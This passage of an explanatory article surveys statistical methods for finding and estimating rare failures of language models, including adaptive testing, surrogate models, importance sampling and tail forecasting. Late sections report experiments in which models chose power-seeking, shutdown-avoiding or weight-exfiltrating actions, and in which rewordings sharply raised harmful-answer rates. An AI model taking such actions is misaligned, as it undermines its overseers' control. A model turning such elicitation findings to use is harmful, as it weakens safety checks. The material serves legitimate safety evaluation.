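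Tests near the middle of the curve give the most information about ability. The curve's slope at any point is *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the variance of a single pass-or-fail result. The information that one result gives about θ is the slope squared divided by the variance, which is also *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5, but only about 0.02 when *p* is 0.98. A success that was almost certain adds little information, so an evaluator would need 13 tests at *p* = 0.98 to learn as much as from one at *p* = 0.5.

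*Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025) describes a system built on this principle. The system starts with an item of average difficulty, updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer, and picks the most informative remaining item. On the exam questions in MMLU, it used a fiftieth as many items as standard methods and gave more valid and less variable results.

Such a system needs a bank of items whose difficulty is already known. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) presents one, along with a way to extend it, under the name Dynamic Boundary Evaluation. The bank covers four behaviours: refusing harmful requests, avoiding needless refusals, following constrained instructions and resisting a user's pressure to change a correct answer. Nine reference models attempted each item 40 times, and a Rasch model fitted to the results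 gave each item's difficulty.

A new model first takes an adaptive test from the bank. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine, a search generates new items by combining a plain request with modifications that make it harder, such as a length limit or a role-play framing. The reward for each new item is 1 − 2|*p̂* − 0.5|, where *p̂* is the observed pass rate, so it is highest for items the model passes half the time. The search tends to add modifications after an easy item and remove them after a hard one, much as in a staircase.

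Wang and colleagues first tried the search on the nine reference models. After calibration, the predicted pass rate on each model's new items averaged between 0.35 and 0.83 and in most cases close to 0.5. Stronger models received harder items, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.97.

They then tested five models from other families, and compared ability estimates from the short adaptive test with estimates from every item in the bank. When a model's ability was inside the reference range, the two estimates differed by 0.13 to 0.24 logits on average, depending on the behaviour. Outside that range, the average gap reached 0.74 logits. For resisting pressure, Phi-4-reasoning-plus had the largest gap, with an estimate of 1.78 on the adaptive test and 3.13 on the full bank. The lower estimate implies that the model would pass an item of difficulty 1.78 half the time, and the higher estimate implies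 79% of the time. Testing it on about 50 new items near its boundary moved the two estimates to 2.35 and 2.96. The new items narrowed the gap in five of the six cases they followed up this way.

The method locates a general level of ability well if the bank has items near that level. It is poor at finding isolated failures, partly by design. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one reference model passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. They give the example of an item that eight models always pass and one always fails, which their filter rejects because its difficulty can't be estimated. That item would be valuable to an evaluator mapping behaviour.

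Hofmann's system has a similar side effect. It cut the number of mislabelled questions it used by 99%. But a mislabelled question looks like an easy question that strong models get wrong for no apparent reason, so the system would also tend to skip easy questions that strong models really do get wrong.

### Success between two limits

On the logistic curve, more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different curve for propensities, which are tendencies, such as willingness to take risks, that a model can have too much or too little of. For example, a reckless model and a timid one would both fail an item that rewards sensible bets.

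They give each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and multiply two logistic curves:

*P* = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ)).

Here θ is the model's propensity, σ is the logistic function, *a* sets the steepness and *A* is a scaling factor. The first curve rises and equals 0.5 at the lower limit, and the second falls and equals 0.5 at the upper limit. Without scaling, the peak of their product depends on how far apart the limits are. For limits of −2 and 4 and a steepness of 1, it is 0.91. The method therefore uses steeper curves for narrow intervals and sets *A* so that the peak is always 1, which leaves the value at each limit close to 0.5. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 everywhere, leaving the ordinary one-sided curve.

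To test the idea, they used prompts to push twelve models towards either end of four propensities, and the estimated propensity usually moved as intended. They also trained a classifier to predict which items a model would get right, using ratings of the abilities each item demands. Adding propensity ratings slightly improved its predictions on six existing test sets. The chance that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure rose by 0.019 on test sets left out of the training, with gains for 10 of 12 models, and by a negligible 0.0015 on sets included in the training. The classifier did not use the two-sided formula, so the improvement supports the ratings more than the exact curve.

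A behaviour map can have the same hill shape when the evaluator varies a setting of the test, as in the concept-injection experiments where success was most common at middle strengths. Bisection can't start from the weakest and strongest settings in that case, because the model fails at both. A search for the point of 50% success can start from a success in the middle, but it will find only the first limit it reaches. An evaluator who suspects a hill has to find one success with a coarse grid and then search for each limit separately.

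### Predicting the whole map

A more flexible approach is to estimate the whole map from the results so far and use that estimate to choose the next test. The estimate is called a surrogate because it stands in for expensive tests of the model. It gives a predicted value and an uncertainty at each untested point. If *f*(*x*) is the failure probability at *x*, the aim is usually to find the failure set {*x* : *f*(*x*) ≥ *t*}, which contains every point where that probability is at least some threshold *t*.

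The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process. It assumes that the values at any group of points follow a joint normal distribution, and that points close together have similar values. A common formula for the covariance of two points is

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = *s*² exp(−(*x* − *x*′)² / 2ℓ²),

where *s* is the uncertainty before any tests and ℓ is the length scale. At a distance of one length scale, the correlation between two values is 0.61. At two length scales it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01. The length scale is therefore a statement about how quickly the model's behaviour can change.

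Given the test results *y*, the prediction and its variance at a new point are

μ = *m* + **k**ᵀ(**K** + *v***I**)⁻¹(*y* − *m*)

σ² = *s*² − **k**ᵀ(**K** + *v***I**)⁻¹**k**.

Here *m* is the value expected before testing, **k** lists the covariances between the new point and the tested ones, **K** holds the covariances among the tested ones, *v* is the noise variance of each result and **I** is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the results, with most of the weight on nearby tests. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation*, a 2013 paper by Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, describes finding a level set from few samples as hopeless without some assumption about the function.

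An evaluator now needs a rule for choosing the next test. Bryan, Schneider and colleagues (2005), in *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries*, explain why always testing the point whose side of the threshold is most doubtful works badly. Once such a rule finds one piece of the boundary, it keeps testing there and ignores the rest of the map. Their alternative, the straddle rule, picks the point with the highest value of

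1.96σ − |μ − *t*|.

The first term rewards uncertainty and the second penalises distance from the threshold.

Suppose the evaluator has tested the invented list-reversing model at every 100th length, and the model passed every test up to length 600 and failed every test from length 700. This example uses a length scale of 50, a threshold of 0.5, a starting expectation of 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, and a noise of 0.1 in each observed rate. The table shows three of the candidate lengths between 100 and 1,000.

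| Length | Predicted failure probability | Uncertainty | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, already tested | 0.015 | 0.098 | −0.29 |
| 250 | 0.032 | 0.303 | 0.13 |
| 650 | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.59 |

The rule picks 650, in the gap where success changed to failure. It would pick 250, which is inside the hole, only after more tests had reduced the uncertainty around 650 to about 0.06.

With a length scale of 200, adaptive sampling might never test a length of 250. The uncertainty there would be only about 0.07 and the score well below zero, so under the surrogate, the point has less than a 5% chance of lying on a boundary. The true failure probability there is 0.95. Fitting the length scale to the results would not reveal the mistake, because tests 100 lengths apart provide no evidence about a feature 24 lengths wide.

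The algorithm by Gotovos and colleagues adds a stopping rule to the same idea. It keeps an interval for every candidate point, and labels the point as above or below the threshold once the whole interval lies on one side, within a small tolerance. It then tests the most ambiguous of the remaining points, and stops when every point has a label. If the interval extends 1.96 times the uncertainty on either side of the prediction, the straddle rule would choose the same point to test.

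They prove that if the true function comes from the assumed Gaussian process, the labels are accurate to within the tolerance with high probability. However, the labels are permanent. With the length scale of 200, length 250 would be labelled a success without being tested.

Adaptive sampling can need far fewer tests when its assumptions hold. Bryan and colleagues tried to map a winding boundary on a smooth two-dimensional test function. Bisection doesn't apply there because the boundary is a curve rather than a point. The straddle rule needed 106 tests on average to classify 99% of the map correctly. Testing wherever uncertainty was highest took 207 and random testing took 617, while testing only the most doubtful points had not reached 99% after 10,000. They drew the candidates for each test at random so that they would not miss a region lying between the points of a grid.

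Later work addresses some of these weaknesses. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) add a variance term to a similar rule and prove that it keeps exploring even if the assumed process is wrong. The proof covers a badly chosen length scale, but only in the limit of many tests. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, adapt these rules to pass-or-fail results, which are normal in experiments on human perception and in tests of language models.

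### Surrogates in practice

To use a surrogate on prompts, an evaluator again has to decide what makes two prompts close. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of closeness. One treats questions as close if earlier models tended to pass or fail them together. The other compares the questions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

To find failures, ProEval narrows the pool to questions whose predicted failure score, plus a multiple of its uncertainty, reaches a threshold. It then tests the questions whose scores are most uncertain. The table compares this method with random choice for Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the text-based surrogate and 100 tests per run. StrategyQA questions need several unstated steps of reasoning, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

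| Questions | Choice of tests | Tests that found a failure | Tests up to the first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Surrogate | 48.0% | 3.0 |
| StrategyQA | Random | 17.3% | 9.3 |
| GSM8K | Surrogate | 30.0% | 4.0 |
| GSM8K | Random | 7.0% | 11.7 |

The surrogate found about three to four times as many failures as random choice, but they were more alike, scoring about 0.7 on a measure of variety where random choice scored 1.0. An evaluator should expect this from a method that looks for cases similar to those that have already failed.

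Huang and colleagues also used ProEval to estimate a model's overall failure rate. Its estimates came within one percentage point of the true rate with 8 to 65 times fewer tests than the other methods, and sometimes needed only one or two. It can use so few tests only because it relies mostly on results from other models. When they used results from badly matched models, the error grew by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models by how they behave, and gives no estimate if the target model's group has fewer than three models.

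The formulas also imply that a surrogate using other models' scores can miss failures unique to the new model. If every earlier model passed a question, that question's failure score has a mean of zero and no variance, so the surrogate predicts success with complete certainty, regardless of results on other questions. The question can therefore never enter the predicted failure set, even if the new model fails it. The text-based version, which produced the results in the table, does not have this particular limitation.

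In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) applied a surrogate to whole skills rather than single questions. Their system, ACE, used a language model to divide mathematics into 78 skills and write 8,529 problems to test them. ACE placed each skill on a two-dimensional map based on its description, and the researchers assumed that scores vary smoothly across the map.

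They compared two rules for choosing which skill to test next, choosing from half the skills and checking the predictions on the other half. One rule picks the skill with the highest uncertainty, and the other picks the one that would most reduce the average uncertainty elsewhere. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the two rules reduced prediction error at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster. They didn't compare either rule with random choice, so the experiment doesn't show how much testing either one saves.

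Neither rule responds directly to failures. The variance formula above depends on the positions of the tests but not their results, so with a fixed length scale both rules would choose the same skills whatever the model answered. In effect, both spread tests across the map. They are slow to add tests around a failure, but a failure is also unlikely to draw tests away from the rest of the map.

The clearest evidence on when a search helps comes from Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*. They trained a small image classifier to recognise digits in ten colours, leaving out some of the 100 digit-colour combinations to create known failures. In one version they left out every 7, in another everything in cyan, and in a third ten random combinations. A language model then chose which combinations to test, and in some runs a surrogate model replaced 10% of its choices with the combination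 the surrogate predicted was most likely to fail.

The search beat the expected pace of random testing by much more when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the ten combinations were scattered. It did best with the missing colour. All three versions had the same number of failing combinations, so the difference came from how those combinations were arranged. Finding a few failures in cyan can help the search locate the others, but finding one on an orange 3 doesn't help it predict whether a pink 8 will fail.

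Martin and colleagues also tested a system that detects nearby aircraft in video, across 1,440 combinations of weather, season, background and other conditions. The surrogate's overrides found failures faster than random ones, and runs with overrides found many more failures than runs without them. But the researchers warn that a search that concentrates on likely failures can miss others unconnected to those already found. Making the overrides random would reduce this risk but slow the search for failures that fit known patterns.

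### Stopping early where results are precise

Evaluators can also use earlier results to decide how many repeats to run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough. It tracks the credible interval, the range that contains the true success rate with a stated probability, here 97%. Testing stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further tests barely narrow it. The tool applies this rule both to repeats of one item and to a whole group of items.

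The nine trial settings covered three kinds of score, each at low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, 10 repeats per item and a target width of 0.05. Stopping early would have saved 57% to 97% of the tests across all settings, and 59% to 84% in those with pass-or-fail scores. The resulting scores differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and 0.022 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1.

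With no prior knowledge of a model's success rate at a test point, 81 successes in a row are enough to make the 97% interval narrower than 0.05. If the model succeeds half the time, reaching that width takes nearly 1,900 tests. An evaluator who stops testing each point once its interval is narrow enough therefore runs many repeats in transition bands and saves tests by running very few where the model seems reliable.

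This method is efficient for estimating an average, but risky for mapping where a model fails. It depends on items within a group being interchangeable, which lengths are not if the model fails at only some of them. Suppose an evaluator treats lengths 1 to 1,000 as one group, and the model always fails in a region 10 lengths wide and succeeds everywhere else. The chance that 81 random tests all miss the region is 44%, and testing would then stop with a precise estimate and no sign of the failure. Treating each length as its own group avoids averaging over different lengths, but leaves the lengths between the tested ones unmeasured.

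Pilditch recognises a related danger, that sampling may stop before a rare success appears. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, which allows more time for one to appear. It has no matching protection above 99%, so evaluators looking for rare failures should reverse the scoring and count failures as successes. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a short guide to the tool, describes a cautious way to adopt it, in which the evaluation runs in full while the tool reports what it would have skipped.

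### Before the first failure

All these methods share a weakness that is easiest to see when the model keeps succeeding. If a fixed rule chooses each test from the results so far, and every result is a success, the next test can only be at one point. Until the first failure, the evaluator is following a list of test points that could have been written in advance, so the search is no more likely to hit a region of failure than a fixed grid with the same points.

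If every test passes, the points an adaptive method has chosen may make a very poor grid. Bisection with rounding up would test 501, 751, 876, 939 and so on towards 1,000, leaving the first 500 lengths untested. A surrogate model does better if its rule for choosing points gives enough weight to uncertainty, and better still if other models' results suggest where to look. Without such outside knowledge, passes alone give no guide to where failures might be, but a score with more than two values can help before any outright failure. The cross-entropy method, for example, moves its tests towards the inputs with the worst scores so far.

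A surrogate with too long a length scale can smooth over a narrow region of failure even after a test has found it. Suppose the evaluator tests every 10th length, and the model fails at 240 and 250 but succeeds at the lengths around them. With a length scale of 200 and the same starting assumptions as before, the surrogate treats the two failures mostly as noise, and its predicted failure probability there rises to only about 0.09. An evaluator who looked at the raw results would notice the two failures immediately.

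### A two-stage design

The remedy is to reserve a share of the tests to cover the range evenly, regardless of the results, and use the rest to follow up what those tests find. None of the studies above measures how large the reserved share should be, but AutoODD's trade-off suggests that this share matters most when failures are likely to be scattered.

The table shows this for the invented list-reversing model, with list lengths from 1 to 1,000. The first pass uses the pairs of neighbouring lengths described earlier.

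| Step | Tests |
|---|---|
| First pass: one test at each length of a pair, with a pair every 20 lengths | 100 |
| Repeats with new items at surprising lengths | about 140 |
| Search for the edges of the hole at 233 to 256 | up to 100 |
| Search for the edges of the failures at odd lengths | up to 80 |
| Ten tests at every 10th length from 620 to 700 | 90 |
| Second pass: pairs halfway between the first ones | 100 |

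The first pass should turn up surprises at the pair of lengths in the hole, at about seven odd lengths between 401 and 599, and at one or two lengths where the model fails by chance. The evaluator runs ten new items at each of these lengths, and at the odd lengths between 401 and 599 where the model happened to succeed, then applies the earlier threshold of three failures in ten. The estimate should exclude the result that prompted the repeats. Otherwise, one chance failure followed by ten successes at a normal length would give an estimated failure rate of 9%.

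Once the repeats have confirmed a region, bisection is a reasonable way to find its edges. Its assumption now has to hold only over the 20 or so lengths between a confirmed failure and the nearest success, and running ten tests at each step makes it unlikely that the search will continue in the wrong half. For the alternating failures, the evaluator bisects over odd lengths alone. In the 600s, the success probability changes gradually and the aim is to measure that slope, so evenly spaced points with ten tests each are enough.

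The whole plan takes about 610 tests. Ten tests at every 10th length would take 1,000 and include no odd lengths.

After the first pass, only the second pass improves the chance of finding something new, but an evaluator under pressure will want to skip it, particularly after finding several problems. If the pairs have a random start, the first pass has a 95% chance of finding any region at least 19 lengths wide where the model fails 95% of the time. The second pass reduces that width to 9 lengths. The 410 or so tests between the two passes describe the known regions in detail but don't change the detectable width elsewhere.

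## Finding rare failures when the inputs are too many for a grid

Spacing has little meaning when the inputs are prompts, or word problems that combine many names, objects and fractions. The evaluator then has to replace the range with a probability distribution over possible inputs, and estimate the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from it.

### A share of the inputs in place of a width

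The earlier formula for random points still applies, with the region's share *v* multiplied by the failure rate *p* inside it. The chance that *N* tests all miss the failure is

(1 − *vp*)^*N*.

A thousand random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure if the model always fails in a region that holds 0.3% of the inputs, or fails a tenth of the time in a region that holds 3%. Measuring a rare failure rate takes far more tests than finding one failure. Estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about 10 million tests.

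A model's failure rate can change with the distribution of prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens from a separate model's vocabulary. Their estimates of how often a model gives extremely long or repetitive answers changed substantially when they used a different vocabulary. They treat the estimates as a common basis for comparing models, not as predictions of what users will see.

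*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that divides its tests between new topics and variations on earlier questions, then groups the failures into recurring kinds. When the search started from MMLU questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 38% of the generated tests wrong and GPT-4o mini 65%. The search favoured questions similar to those the models had already got wrong, so neither figure is a failure rate in ordinary use.

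### Where three models failed on school mathematics

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, the study by Kim and colleagues that found the failures on the fraction 2/7, combines a search for failures with a fixed distribution. They took nine school mathematics problems, turned the names and numbers in each into parameters, and generated about 100,000 equally likely variants per problem. For each variant, they took a majority vote over 4 to 24 of the model's answers and counted ties as failures. Voting removes most chance errors and leaves the inputs that a model repeatedly gets wrong.

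The table shows the three model-problem pairs they highlight. The share of variants follows from the number of values each parameter can take.

| Model | Value | Share of variants | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 cup of water in a ratio of sugar to water | 1 in 15 | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2/7 of the balls are blue | 1 in 31 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a field of 35 hectares or square yards | 1 in 9 | 81% |

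Qwen converted cups into teaspoons although the problem didn't ask for it, and gpt-oss-20b calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini miscalculated 35 × 43.

The models usually succeed even on these values, which account for most of the failures. On its problem, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.03% to 0.14% of variants, depending on the number of votes. If 82% of those failures involve 2/7, the model still answers at least 96% of the variants with 2/7 correctly. An evaluator who tested each of the 31 fractions once would almost certainly have seen the model succeed on 2/7.

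The failing region is often a combination of values. With 16 votes, Gemini's failures on the field problem were as concentrated as possible on two parameters at once, so practically all of them had both 35 and 43. That combination occurs in one variant in 540, and Gemini failed on 0.095% of all variants, so it failed on about half of those with the combination.

### The cross-entropy method step by step

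Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn a sampling distribution, *Q*, that produces failing inputs more often than the original distribution, *P*.

1. Start with *Q* equal to *P*, so every value of every parameter is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from *Q* and test the model on them.
3. Keep only the inputs on which the model failed, and give each one the weight *w* = *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*), where *z* is the input.
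4. For each value of each parameter, divide the total weight of the failures that contain it by the total weight of all the failures. This share is the value's new probability.
5. Move *Q* a tenth of the way towards the new probabilities, and repeat from step 2 for ten rounds.
6. Mix some of the original distribution back in, so that the final one is (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*P*, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5.
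7. Draw the final tests from this mixture and correct for the biased choice of inputs.

The correction is importance sampling. If *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and *Q* now stands for the final mixture, the estimated failure rate over *M* tests is

(1/*M*) Σ *f*(*z*) · *P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*).

If the mixture picks an input 20 times as often as the original distribution would, a failure on that input therefore counts for a twentieth as much.

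In an invented problem, one parameter has 50 equally likely values. The model fails half the time on one value and never on the others, so its true failure rate is 1%. The method has learned to pick the failing value 60% of the time. After mixing with λ = 0.1, the probability of picking that value is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.542, and each failure has a weight of 0.02/0.542, or about 0.037. The table shows what an evaluator would expect from 1,000 tests.

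| Sampling | Tests on the failing value | Failures | Weight of each | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 10 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.31 points |
| Learned | 542 | 271 | 0.037 | 1.0% | 0.05 points |

Original sampling would need about 37 times as many tests to be equally precise.

The mixing in step 6 protects against failures that the method has not found. Suppose the model also fails half the time on a second value, which makes the true rate 2%, and *Q* now picks that value only once in 10,000 tests. Without mixing, 95% of runs would include no failure at that value and would give an estimate of about 1%. In most of the other runs, a single failure there, with a weight of 200, would raise the estimate to about 21%. Almost every run would therefore give a wrong estimate, although the estimates would average out to the true rate over many runs.

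With λ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, and a run of 1,000 tests contains about one failure on the second value on average, but none about 35% of the time. In a region that the method has not learned about, the full run is little better at finding failures than the 100 tests drawn from the original distribution would be alone. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the chance of missing the second value to below 1%, but leaves fewer tests for measuring the known failures.

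Engineers who use the method on physical systems know this danger. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that the method can systematically underestimate a failure rate without anyone noticing. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) adds that the estimates become less stable when the failures form several separate regions.

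### What the savings depend on

Kim and colleagues calculate their method's saving by dividing the number of ordinary random tests needed for a 99% confidence interval of a given width by the number their method needs for the same width, including the tests used for learning. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini on the field problem with 16 votes. On the same problem, the saving was less than threefold with 8 votes and almost nothing with 4, because failures on other inputs remained when there were fewer votes. Across the 17 pairs with results at the largest number of votes and λ = 0.1, the median saving was 4.6-fold. The method saved nothing on another problem, where Gemini failed on 2.6% of the variants with no strong pattern.

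The method achieved these figures with well-chosen settings. Kim and colleagues tried many batch sizes and reported the best trade-offs between testing effort and precision. They counted only settings whose intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repetitions. Checking this required answers to every variant, which they already had but an evaluator facing a new set of inputs would not.

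Like the adaptive methods described earlier, this one gains nothing until it finds a failure, because a round without one leaves *Q* unchanged. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, there is about a 61% chance that ten rounds of 500 tests would find no failures. Nine of the 27 pairs of model and problem had no failures among about 100,000 variants with 8 votes, and Kim and colleagues excluded them when calculating the savings. The lowest failure rate they could measure, rather than only bound, was 0.017%, which is closer to four nines than to five.

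Scores with more than two values let the method start sooner. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a version of the cross-entropy method that treats the worst fraction of each batch as failures and tightens the threshold round by round. Eshra and colleagues climb towards severe behaviour in a similar way. They keep the worst share *p*₀ of the answers, make small changes to the prompts behind them, and repeat with a higher threshold. The estimated probability after *k* completed levels is

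*p*₀^*k* × (share of the last batch that reaches the target).

If *p*₀ is 0.1, three levels and a final share of 0.3 give an estimated failure rate of 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. Eshra and colleagues needed as few as 200 tests for an estimate. But the search works only if bad answers lead towards worse ones. Nothing guides it towards a severe failure surrounded by ordinary answers.

### Forecasting the worst of many future queries

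In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 0.001 will normally pass a single test, yet it is much closer to failure than one with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

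They convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that the logarithm of the share of queries above a high score often falls in nearly a straight line:

ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*.

Here *S*(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The constants *a* and *b* are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in *n* should exceed is then −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

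The next table shows an invented case in which one query in 100 exceeds a probability of 0.0001 and one in 1,000 exceeds 0.001. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75.

| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Probability for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.006 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.05 |

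In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling answers.

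The forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a bell curve fitted to all the scores. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000. A reported 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so an evaluator can't treat the typical error as an upper limit.

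The forecasts were more accurate for behaviour closer to what matters in practice. For full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku, they correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, system prompts gave a model different roles, and the model then chose between two actions, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose that action were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 in the cases that needed a forecast because no tested prompt had made that choice more likely than not.

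The method underestimated the worst query in only 34% of the main forecasts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) attribute this kind of overestimation to the way the fit places the highest test scores, which tends to make the line too steep. They also show that the forecast can be too low if the tail bends upwards beyond the tested scores, or if future queries include a rare kind that the test set lacks.

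They found that forecasts of a model starting its answer with an offensive word were too low on real user prompts marked as toxic. This held for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast for Qwen3-0.6B from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the worst result among another 2,050 prompts.

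The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until its tail follows the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. The method helps a developer who can retrain the model, but not an outside evaluator who can't.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A model can fail on rare occasions even when the prompt is fixed, because its answer may differ each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

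To avoid so much sampling, they made an unsafe version of each model by adding a pattern to its internal activations. They sampled from that version and multiplied each harmful answer by

(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

This is the same correction as in the cross-entropy method, applied to answers rather than inputs. It matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

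The estimated chance of a harmful answer varies greatly between wordings of the same request, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% in the worst rewording.

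They also used 30% of the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the split was random, so the 70% would have contained seven or eight rewordings of a typical request. This is a weak test of how well the forecast would work on a new kind of request, because the unseen prompts were only new wordings of familiar ones.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied models that developers have fine-tuned to make a failure rarer. In their running example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking timing information. The model fails when it writes a plain equality test instead.

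ALE amplifies the failure by reversing the training. For each possible next token *u*, it computes

ln *p*_α(*u*) = ln *p*_before(*u*) + α[ln *p*_before(*u*) − ln *p*_after(*u*)] + constant.

An α of −1 gives the model after training, and an α of 0 gives the model before training. Values above 0 go past the earlier model until failures are common. The location step finds a suitable α without judging any answers, by measuring how far the amplified model's outputs differ from the earlier model's.

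The estimation step then uses one batch of 1,024 judged answers. In the running example, 124 of them (12%) failed at the chosen α of 4.5. The token probabilities of those failures also give the slope of the log failure rate against α, which allows a straight-line extrapolation to the trained model at α = −1. With an invented slope of 1.5, the trained model's failure rate would be 0.12 × e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 3 in 100,000. An error of 0.2 in the slope would change that estimate by a factor of three.

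Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The method needs the full token probabilities of both models, and all the tests used short pieces of code from versions of one model.

### When the unseen failures are of another kind

All these methods extrapolate from what they have sampled to failures they have not sampled. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this extrapolation directly by checking whether the amplified model wrote the same failing programs as the real one. The table shows six of their twelve harder coding targets. Coverage is the share of the real model's failures whose exact program also appeared in the amplified batch. The other columns divide each estimate by the directly measured rate, so a perfect estimate scores 1.

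| Task and training step | Coverage | ALE's straight line | Importance weights, same batch | Importance weights, separately chosen batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 329, step 10 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 502, step 8 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 502, step 9 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 347, step 6 | 61% | 1.26 | 4.56 | 1.58 |
| 329, step 7 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 326, step 6 | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

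Importance weights worked well and were more accurate than the straight line when coverage was nearly complete, but they could be wrong by a factor of more than 70 when it was poor. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, meaning that the altered model gives too little probability to failures that matter under the original model.

A confidence interval does not reveal the problem. For the first task, the 95% interval for the ratio in the fourth column ran from 0.008 to 0.02, far below 1, because resampling a batch can't add a kind of failure that the batch lacks. Seeing many failures in a batch doesn't rule out the problem either. In a separate experiment, Reichherzer and colleagues amplified the failures further than the location step recommended. The median error stayed at a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low because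 the new batch lacked one answer that had supplied 99% of the estimate at a milder setting.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an altered one. They give more of the budget to partly written answers whose internal signals suggest that a failure is coming. A failure with no early signs would get no extra samples, so the method relies on an assumption about the signals instead of one about an altered model.

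The same problem arises with inputs. Suppose one query in 10,000 belongs to a kind that always makes the model fail, and no other query comes close to causing a failure. A test set of 1,000 queries would miss that kind about 90% of the time, while 90,000 later queries would include nine of them on average. A line fitted to the ten highest test scores would then be based only on other kinds of query. Even a test set of 10,000 would miss the rare kind more than a third of the time.

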